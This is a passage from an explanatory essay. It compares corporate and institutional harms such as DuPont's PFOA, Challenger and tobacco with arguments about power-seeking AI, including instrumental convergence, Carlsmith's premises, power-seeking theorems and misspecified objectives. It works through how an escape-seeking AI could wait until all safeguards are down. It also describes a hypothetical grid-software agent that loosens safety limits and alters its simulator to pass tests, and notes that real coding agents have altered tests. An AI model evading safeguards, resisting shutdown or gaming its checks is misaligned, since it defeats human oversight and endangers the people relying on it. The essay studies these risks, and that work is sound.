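DuPont also worked to keep outsiders ignorant. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 the recipients of a memo on PFOA's effects got numbered copies, which they had to return for shredding. When tests around the plant found more PFOA than the company's own limit of 1 part per billion, DuPont raised the limit to 150. It also hired two former senior EPA officials to handle its communications with regulators. In the early 2000s, when 3M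 announced that it would stop supplying PFOA, DuPont began to make its own. By the obstacle test, DuPont was pursuing the goal of continuing to make Teflon with PFOA without paying for the consequences, and making its neighbours sick did not further that goal.

### How engineers got used to damaged rockets

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from holding back hot gas. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from the US space agency NASA, and the temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). NASA needed the income from frequent flights, so managers appeared to have knowingly risked lives to keep to the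 schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger disaster as an example of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but that she found something completely different in the archives. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) argues that the managers accused of breaking NASA's rules had followed them, and that the disaster was a mistake.

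The mistake took years to develop. Engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters. When a shuttle came back with some, they treated it as a new risk, looked for the cause, fixed it and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Most flights had no such damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When another problem appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the *normalisation of deviance*. Worries about cost and schedule discouraged grounding the shuttle for long tests. Senior officials had little chance of spotting the trend, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on what the engineers responsible for each part told them.

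The decision to launch *Challenger* came after a conference call between 34 people in three places, with no video. Thiokol's engineers had rushed to prepare their charts, and NASA's managers criticised the charts unusually harshly, finding errors in them that contradicted the case for waiting. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, and their managers reversed the recommendation to wait. People at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere were expecting a cancellation. The engineers had the data to plot temperature against damage for every previous launch, but nobody had thought to do it. Two investigators made that chart after the disaster and found a clear relationship.

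One can accept all this and still blame the managers. The people who knew the boosters best had told them to wait, and the managers demanded as much proof to delay the launch as they would have to go ahead. Vaughan agrees that pressure to launch mattered, but thinks it mainly influenced what seemed reasonable to everyone, including the engineers. Her best evidence is that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The one who did fear a catastrophe had said nothing because he didn't think it was his place. If even the engineers who objected did not expect deaths, the managers were probably not weighing deaths against the schedule.

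Vaughan also argues that punishing the people involved leaves their successors under the same pressures. In 2003 foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing another seven people. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had begun to regard it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan took part in the investigation, and the report reached conclusions similar to hers about *Challenger*. One repeat is weak evidence about whether replacing people prevents accidents, but it suggests that NASA's problem was not confined to a few reckless managers in 1986.

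People can get used to calculated wrongdoing in the same way. Vaughan mentions American executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment. They knew this was illegal, but it was normal in their industry, so it didn't strike them as deviant. She also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that only two involved carefully weighing costs and benefits. Companies may calculate more often than public bodies, but DuPont's managers could also have drifted into wrongdoing, since the company had been releasing PFOA for 33 years before they met to discuss it.

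### Accidents that careful people cause

NASA ignored a warning, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters even if everyone is careful. He meant systems that are both *complex*, so that failures combine in ways nobody anticipated, and *tightly coupled*, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which he blamed on the system rather than its operators.

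A rough calculation shows why complexity is dangerous. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each pair of parts has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of failing together and causing a disaster. There are 499,500 pairs, so the risk of disaster is about 5 per cent a year. A plant with 2,000 parts has almost two million pairs and an annual risk of about 18 per cent. Safety devices are parts too, so adding them can create new ways to fail.

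A group at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous operations with few serious failures. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. These *high-reliability organisations* fail far less often than theories of organisation predict. Researchers in this tradition recommend constant training and vigilance, and learning from near misses as well as accidents.

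It is hard to say who is right, partly because a clean record doesn't prove much. A plant with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has a 74 per cent chance of getting through thirty years without one. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the Berkeley findings are of much use for complex, high-risk systems. An organisation can also be reliable but unsafe. People at NASA reliably followed the launch procedures, and *Challenger* was still lost. But *Challenger* is not a good example for Perrow either, because the engineers had years to deal with a weakness they knew about.

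If Perrow is right about even a few technologies, those technologies can cause disasters without greed, carelessness or a cover-up. The people most responsible would be those who chose to build the system, perhaps decades earlier.

### Petrol, cigarettes and painkillers

Some of the largest industrial harms came from ordinary products that worked as their makers intended. American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923 because it made engines run better. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points each. The average was 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970. National blood tests go back only to 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier exposure from the amount of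 leaded petrol sold. Paint and pipes contributed too, but petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

The makers of leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 it killed several workers producing the additive, and the next year doctors warned at a government conference that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. But nobody knew then that small doses lower children's intelligence, and McFarland and colleagues note that people regarded even the exposures of the 1970s as harmless. The makers were at least negligent, because they sold a known poison without finding out what small doses do. The US government could have stopped them in 1925 but let sales continue, and it didn't ban leaded petrol for cars completely until 1996. Any one oil company that refused to sell it would probably have lost customers to the others. Its inventors were harder to replace because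 they held the patent, and they might have promoted alcohol as an additive instead.

Cigarettes killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* (Proctor, 2012). That is more than a third as many as the 266 million deaths since 1800 on Althaus et al.'s list of intentional mass killings. Proctor estimates one death for every million cigarettes smoked, with a delay of about 25 years. At a penny of profit per cigarette, a company makes about $10,000 per death.

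Cigarette companies knew early on of evidence linking smoking to cancer. In 1946 the research director of Lorillard, an American cigarette maker, wrote privately that there was enough evidence to suspect a link. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research for his superiors and thought that tobacco smoke probably contained carcinogens. The same year American Tobacco paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was to blame, and learned that it was the tobacco.

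On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette manufacturers, all except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They agreed on a campaign to dispute the evidence that smoking causes cancer and call for more research. It worked well enough that in 1960 only a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. In the 1970s the industry measured the effect of one of its films and found that the proportion of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 75 to 57 per cent after they watched it.

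If one manufacturer had closed, its rivals would have sold cigarettes to its customers. But competition might also have saved lives. Around the time of the Plaza meeting, a research director at one company said it would be wonderful to beat the competition to a cancer-free cigarette. Instead the companies stuck to an agreement, which firms in the safeguard game find very difficult. This agreement was easier to keep, because a company that broke it would have had to admit that its existing cigarettes caused cancer. Governments could have acted on the published evidence by the mid-1950s, but the companies' campaign gave them a reason to wait.

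Opioid painkillers provide the best evidence on whether a rival would have stepped in. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996 and promoted it to family doctors with false claims that patients were unlikely to abuse it. At the time, five states, including California, Texas and New York, required doctors to fill in a form in triplicate for such drugs, with one copy for the state. After finding that doctors in these states were unenthusiastic about the drug, Purdue's market researchers recommended promoting it only in other states.

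*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compares how overdose deaths changed in the two groups of states. Before 1996 the five triplicate states had higher death rates but similar trends. Afterwards they received less than half as much OxyContin, and their overdose deaths rose much more slowly. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 45 per cent fewer opioid overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had also had the forms. The forms alone can't explain this, because Indiana and Michigan had dropped theirs two years before the launch, and deaths there rose about as sharply as in states that had never used them.

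All five states had abandoned the forms by 2004, so other opioid makers could then have done there what Purdue had not. Yet deaths kept rising more slowly there than elsewhere. No rival seems to have fully made up for Purdue's absence, which undermines Purdue's defence that doctors and illegal suppliers were to blame. Doctors could have refused to write the prescriptions, and the federal regulator could have rejected a label stating that OxyContin's slow release was "believed to reduce" abuse, but both relied partly on what Purdue told them. In 2010 Purdue replaced the original pills with a version that was harder to abuse, but this came too late for many users, who switched to heroin.

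### Hiding the harm

There is little sign that anyone in these companies wanted people to fall ill or die. Purdue wanted sales, and when some states required a paper prescription form that made selling harder, it turned to other states. An organisation trying to spread addiction would have tried harder to get round the form.

But the tobacco companies did want the public to doubt that smoking causes cancer, and people at DuPont did want to keep PFOA's effects from regulators and neighbours. They planned for this, and changed their methods when new evidence threatened to expose them. So usually nobody aims at the deaths, but often somebody does aim at the ignorance that allows them to continue. At NASA, if Vaughan is right, nobody aimed at either, since nobody there was hiding the damage to the boosters.

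Concealment also makes harm more profitable by lowering the chance of getting caught and postponing the penalty. DuPont was partly responsible for the 33-year delay that made polluting profitable. If it had expected to pay its $670 million settlement after five years instead, the settlement alone would have had a present value of about $420 million in 1984. The incinerator would then have been the cheaper choice unless the executives put their chance of getting caught below about 5 per cent.

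## Are companies and states optimisers themselves?

By 2003 most of the directors who had run DuPont in 1984 were dead or retired, but the company was still making Teflon with PFOA and finding ways around any obstacles. If the pursuit continued after the people changed, DuPont itself may have been pursuing something. Anyone who accepts this can object that harm produced by institutions doesn't really differ from harm that somebody aims at, because the institution itself is doing the aiming.

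Companies, states and markets are optimisers in the broad sense. It is harder to say whether they are goal-directed, meaning that they choose their actions for the results they expect.

### Positions that no member holds

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organisations are agents. He defines an agent as something that has states that work as beliefs and goals, and can act on them. A company with market research, a profit target and a staff seems to qualify. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as rational agents, and List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested agent better than any human. If we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without calling it an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. He doesn't extend this to workers on strike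 or villagers who build something together, because in those cases the agents are still the individuals.

A puzzle about voting makes it harder to argue that "DuPont wanted to keep selling Teflon" is only shorthand for what its managers wanted. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law he is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it.

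| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority finds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but also that he isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the court decides the case by its votes on liability, the defendant wins and the court contradicts its own findings. If it decides by its votes on the two premises, it is consistent, but it holds him liable when two of its three members think he isn't.

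A group can even decide against the wishes of all its members. In another of their examples, a company's employee-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three would vote against the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a company that votes on each condition separately will buy the guard.

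Such contradictions needn't be rare. If the three judges answered the two premises by tossing coins, the majority would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9 per cent of cases, and in a very large group the figure would approach 25 per cent. List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can guarantee consistency if it allows members to hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally, decides every question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always gives an answer.

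A group that wants to be consistent sometimes has to overrule its majority. A political party might vote for lower taxes and later for more defence spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, it is then committed to cutting other spending, even if most of its members oppose the cuts. "The party favours cuts" is then true, but it can't be shorthand for what most members favour.

But members can get round this. If the votes on the premises decide the case, Judge A can save the defendant by pretending to think there was no valid contract. If members often vote like this, the group's positions depend on what particular people want, and studying those people will explain more than studying the group. Having consistent positions also isn't the same as pursuing a goal, since a court can be consistent without steering the world towards any outcome.

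Even a group with a goal can cause harm that is not part of that goal. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but according to List, no one was ever held legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. He thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap. He may well be right, but the company was trying to run ferries, and the sinking did not serve that aim. Calling an institution an agent lets us ask what it intended, but it may still not have intended the harm.

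### Planning and selection

Something can reliably bring about an outcome without looking for new ways to do it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy one house very well, but it doesn't work out how to tidy a house, so there is no reason to expect it to cope with unfamiliar circumstances. Grace calls such machines *weak pseudo-agents*.

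Much of a ministry's work is like this. A passport office turns applications into passports by fixed rules, and when a case fits none of them, the clerk puts the file aside until somebody writes a new rule. Grace notes that employers often prefer predictable rule-followers to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. But officials can start planning when their superiors reward results, so a ministry that just follows rules in one decade may plan in the next. The Siberian policeman, for example, invented "simplified procedures" to get through more executions.

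A market works mostly by selection, which, unlike planning, can't prepare for a change before it happens. Suppose an industry consists of 500 equally large workshops, each following its founder's recipe without thinking about it. 490 of them clean metal parts with a solvent that the government has said it will ban in two years, and the other ten happen to use a different one. Nothing changes until the ban takes effect, when the 490 workshops close. If the survivors then grow by 20 per cent a year, the industry takes more than twenty years to regain its old size. If no workshop had happened to use the other solvent, the industry would have disappeared. A single company that owned all 500 workshops could have started testing substitutes on the day of the announcement, and could also have lobbied against the ban.

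Selection can only keep what somebody has already tried, and it can't prepare for an obstacle. Real markets do much better than these workshops because the firms in them plan. American airlines, for example, looked for a way round fare controls and responded with better meals, though the market itself seemed to have found the solution.

Firms are shaped by both planning and selection. Their managers make plans, and competition removes firms whose plans don't make enough money, whatever else those plans achieve. An economy full of planners can therefore produce outcomes that none of them planned.

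### Why haven't corporations destroyed us?

If companies are powerful agents whose goals differ from ours, they look rather like the machines that worry AI researchers. Grace uses this resemblance to challenge the standard argument for AI catastrophe, which holds, very roughly, that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will conflict badly with ours, and that the systems will be able to take control. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that most of the argument still applies. Corporations pursue goals and seek power, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would choose, and they can do things far beyond any individual. Yet most people don't regard them as a threat to human existence, so the argument seems to prove too much.

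*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she should have looked at states, the most powerful human organisations. Several have built nuclear arsenals, and there have been many apparent near misses. States also stop companies from acquiring such weapons or becoming rivals, so the companies' record may reflect state restraint. The East India Company, which was less restrained, ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. But no state has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last for ever. The reply leaves open whether governments' record strengthens or weakens the case for worrying about AI.

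Another answer is that corporations aren't superhuman in the way that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, minds that are better than ours, and large groups of ordinary minds that achieve more together. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, companies come closest to the last of these, and only in a limited sense. A company can design an airliner that no individual could. But as Grace herself remarks in a footnote, if a mathematical problem is too hard for every person alive, it is too hard for all of them together.

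Grace expects such replies. She thinks that if corporations are safe because they are made of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be dangerous, the argument about AI has to include those conditions and explain why they don't also protect us from AI. That is a fair demand, and it is easier to meet for some of these limits than for others.

Companies can't act without employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. This didn't protect DuPont's neighbours, because the harm was slow and few people understood it. But a company that set out to kill everyone would need help from people who would die too. AI removes this limit to the extent that it replaces employees. List points out that AI systems, once in operation, can run with little or no human input, which no group agent can do. Developers could train AI systems to refuse terrible orders, but the protection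 would depend on how well the training worked.

The aims of a company's members also conflict. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post about "unfriendly AI" (UFAI), describes corporations as AIs built out of people, but poor ones, because information passes down the hierarchy much better than up it. If each of six layers of management passes on 80 per cent of the bad news it receives, only about 26 per cent reaches the top (0.8<sup>6</sup>). A machine that read every report itself would lose none of it. Copies of one AI model might also share their aims more fully than employees do, although copies that serve rival departments could have reasons to hide things from one another. Better information at the top would also prevent some disasters. China's leaders might have acted sooner in 1959 if they had known how much grain the villages really had.

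Companies also make decisions at human speed, which gives everyone else time to react. A company that decided things a hundred times faster than DuPont would need only four months to make the decisions DuPont made in the 33 years before the 1984 meeting. AI would speed up a company's decisions much more than their physical effects, because chemicals would still take years to build up in people's blood and factories would still take time to build. Regulators could use AI too, but courts and parliaments are slow partly because they have to hear people out.

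Of the limits on firms, the need for customers is the one AI is least likely to remove by itself. In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagines robots replacing workers and then corporations themselves being automated, until the economy resembles a strategy game in which players mine resources to conquer territory that holds more resources, "and so on forever". He admits that he probably went too far. Robots can replace a firm's workers, but to do without human customers, firms would have to trade mainly with one another and keep the proceeds. At present people own the shares and can demand the profits. Firms could keep the profits only if the law changed or the owners lost the power to enforce their claims, which is roughly what happens in some of Critch's scenarios.

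Grace is right, then, that power and the wrong goals aren't enough for catastrophe. But corporations' safe record depends on limits that AI would weaken, in particular the speed at which people work and the need for willing staff, so it is poor evidence about systems without those limits. The limits restrain both competition between companies and each company's pursuit of its own goals, so people on both sides of the dispute should worry about weakening them.

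### When to call something an agent

Critch advises against treating agent-agnostic processes as agents, because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who insist, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives an informal definition under which an agent could be any process that runs across several other agents and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. His friends walking to a restaurant would probably count as an agent by this definition. The idea has some merit, since he notes that it can be easier to stop one friend from going by persuading the whole group than by persuading that friend alone.

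He would rather people looked for what keeps a process moving in the same direction. Competitive pressure, for example, favours faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first. Describing this pressure as an agent suggests that it has beliefs someone could correct or a plan someone could expose. A government can't threaten or bargain with competition as it could with DuPont, but it can change what competition rewards.

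List discusses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if treating it as one is a useful way to predict much of its behaviour. List thinks successful prediction is only evidence of agency. That difference hardly matters to someone trying to prevent a disaster, for whom the most useful predictions are about how something will respond when somebody gets in its way. So it makes sense to call something an agent where doing so predicts that response.

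By this criterion, DuPont was an agent when it came to Teflon, because anyone who expected it to look for a way round each new obstacle would have been right. Nazi Germany was also an agent in the murder of the Jews, even though some of its own ministries objected. The passport office isn't one, because when its usual procedure is blocked, it lets the files pile up instead of looking for another way to process them.

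NASA is a less clear case. It lost *Columbia* in much the same way as *Challenger*, after continuing to fly with damage it didn't understand. An agent that weighed lives and money against its schedule should have learned from *Challenger* to stop doing this, since another accident would be far worse than a delay. Vaughan's account of how people come to accept a danger would have been a better guide to what NASA did.

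## Why do some researchers think the main danger is an AI with goals of its own?

An AI whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would want more computers, and the land and electricity to run them, even if it had no interest in people. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't calculate while it was off. In 2014 Nick Bostrom built a general argument on examples like this. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom thinks that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal, but that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones. They would try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. Bostrom calls these *convergent instrumental goals*, and he thinks they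 give us reason to fear that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building machines far more intelligent than people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, they note that drivers have many destinations, but almost all drivers sometimes need to stop for fuel. They also stress that the machine they fear would be indifferent to people, not malicious. It would intend people's deaths as a means if it killed them because they might switch it off, but would foresee and accept their deaths if it used up the land they needed for food.

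### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into steps that people can accept or reject separately. Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers the following claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power could do for them.
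2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will go on until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
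6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He calls a system "highly capable" if it is better than the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. His planners are goal-directed systems, but a planner may have no model of power, so he adds a third condition, *strategic awareness*. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board. A strategically aware system could predict the effects of gaining more computing power or trying to stop people from turning it off.

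Carlsmith gave the first claim about a 65 per cent chance of being true, and all six together about 5 per cent. So he gave the other five a joint chance of about 8 per cent (0.05/0.65) if the first is true. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because of how a power-seeking AI would respond to resistance. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to spread. The same is true of the PFOA from DuPont's plant, where people got round the obstacles. A power-seeking AI would both do the damage and work out how to defeat the clean-up. He thinks that other AI failures could still do a lot of harm, but that people would have a much better chance of noticing and stopping them before they became existential.

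Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, each out of order on one day in ten, independently of the others. If a machine malfunctions on a random day, the chance that all three are down is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in a thousand. But an AI with the goal of escaping, if it could tell which safeguards were working, could wait for a day when all three were down. The chance of at least one such day in three years is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.999<sup>1095</sup>). Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce this to about 10 per cent, so precautions still help, but much less than against an accident. This rough calculation also assumes that nobody notices the AI checking the safeguards.

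### Would an AI want that much power?

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by accumulating resources first, since that would delay the milk.

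To see what remains of Bostrom's list, Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which kinds of action it would be more likely than chance to choose. He finds tendencies to leave less to chance, to keep its desires unchanged and to choose actions that open up more choices later, but no general tendency to seek survival, technology or resources. The third tendency is uncertain, because a step that opens up more choices usually also leaves more to chance. In a reply to readers, Gallow said he had no idea which of these effects would matter more in a particular decision. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author, disputes the second tendency, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

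In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says he thinks the argument moves from a weak claim to a much stronger one. He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To get from "power is useful" to catastrophe, one has to show that many AI systems would pursue power, and would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their competitors.

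Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. A simple case illustrates it. Suppose a patient agent will end up permanently in one of six states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign six different rewards to the states in every possible order, being switched off has the highest reward in only a sixth of the orders, so the agent does best by staying on in the other five sixths.

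Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with ten states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, and which it can't leave once it has entered. The same counting argument implies that the agent will choose to count sheep in ten cases out of fifteen, which would give developers an easy way to make AI harmless. But if that conclusion is wrong because an intelligent agent would see that the ten states are all much like being switched off, then counting states didn't tell us much about the original switch either.

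Thorstad also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four actions, helping would usually not rank highest, but that gives us no reason to think that a decent person will mug her.

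This is a good reply to the theorem, but it leaves open whether AI systems will be like the decent person. Thorstad points out that almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree, and that many misalignments, such as valuing green tea slightly too highly, are harmless. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about humanity losing power. He doubts that people will build such a system by accident, because language models understand instructions well. He told GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

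That is evidence that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has a task to finish and no one is asking about ethics. Thorstad himself distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in an earlier paper. Some coding agents have altered the tests meant to check their work, though they could probably have explained why that was cheating.

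Tarsney (2025), a more sympathetic critic, thinks the power-seeking claim is partly true. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results. Like most writers on the subject, he assumes that the agent consistently chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. On that assumption, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second would and more.

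Real options are usually hard to rank by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of any one to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first option, because it can rule out the disaster. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose the second, because it gets a 25 per cent chance of that outcome instead of 11 per cent. So if we don't know an agent's goals, we can't predict which option it will choose by asking which gives it more power.

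Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could achieve almost any goal, so many agents might take large risks to get it. He thinks the argument predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous. The danger from an AI's own goals may therefore depend on how power is distributed around it.

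None of these critics has shown that AI systems won't seek power. Gallow and Thorstad mainly show that nobody has yet derived power-seeking from general facts about rationality, and Tarsney thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### Why more capability could make a bad objective worse

Another argument for the same danger does not assume that an AI's goals are random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer who tries to tell an AI what to aim for but leaves things out.

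In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome is a whole course of future events, and a function r* scores each outcome by how much the designer likes it. The designer's preferences are too complicated to write out in full, so the AI gets a simpler substitute, r̂. It then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected r̂. They call this kind of objective *consequentialist* because only the outcome counts, not how the AI brought it about.

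They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless, because it doesn't know enough to do serious damage. The other robot understands the world extremely well but pursues an arbitrary objective, such as making its camera record whatever images an untrained network scores highly. It might have to rearrange the world drastically to get those images. In the situations the model is meant to describe, the designer's average score is well above zero with the first robot (V<sub>0</sub>) and close to zero with the second. An AI's performance is *catastrophic* if it falls below a threshold between these two averages.

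By the main theorem, a fully capable AI can stay above the threshold only if the substitute contains at least D/p bits of information about r*. D measures how much information it takes to pick out safe outcomes, and p is the chance that a capable AI, if it tried, would bring about the outcome it can achieve most reliably.

In a simplified case, one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a score of 1, and the rest score 0. The designer wants a safe result at least half the time, so D is 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. But the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about, so the AI needs something like a list of alternatives to work through until it reaches one it can achieve. If p is one in a million, the list needs about a million entries, and the minimum is about 4 million bits. A person who tells the AI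 which of two answers is better provides at most one bit.

If p is one in a billion, the designer needs about 4 billion bits, or roughly 500 megabytes. That is a lot of comparisons, but it is far less data than the text developers already use to train language models, although most of that text has little to do with what people want. The theorem is therefore worrying only if the real figures are much worse, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They estimate that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and nobody has measured either number.

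Some researchers give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it edited code at random, hardly anyone would accept its changes. But in this example the agent is extremely capable, and it is rewarded for reducing outages and for good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer can forbid any trick they think of, but there are too many to list in advance.

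Colombia's army and the factory inspectors also had bad targets, but there were limits to how far people could exploit them. Marklund and colleagues prove that such limits can be valuable. In their version, the AI maximises λ times its expected r̂, minus a penalty for departing from the best behaviour available to someone who knows nothing. When λ is close to zero, the AI behaves almost like the harmless robot, and as λ grows, it comes closer to ignoring the penalty and pursuing r̂ alone. Their result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, is that however little information the designer provides, some r̂ and some λ above zero give a better result than V<sub>0</sub>, as long as some default policies might really be better than others.

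Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. But the theorem doesn't specify how large λ can safely be. A developer who raises λ gradually may see steady improvements until shortly before losses begin, and so will be tempted to continue.

The catastrophe theorem also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment, and that the AI then finds the best possible policy for that objective. It further assumes that the score of one outcome reveals nothing about the score of any other. That is not true of human preferences, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes share a score, and they argue that in some cases the designer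 needs just as much information as before. Even in that version, the score of one group of outcomes reveals nothing about the score of another group.

The abstract claims that the results apply to any objective that today's AI industry produces, but they don't necessarily apply to the AI systems it sells. Developers usually train a system on an objective, then stop changing the system before people start using it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything by then. It may still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when it would be safe to future research. They think updating the objective as the AI works would make the designer's task easier.

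### Do AI models fail consistently?

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models do this by giving them each task at least 30 times. They divided each model's error into *bias*, the part that stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

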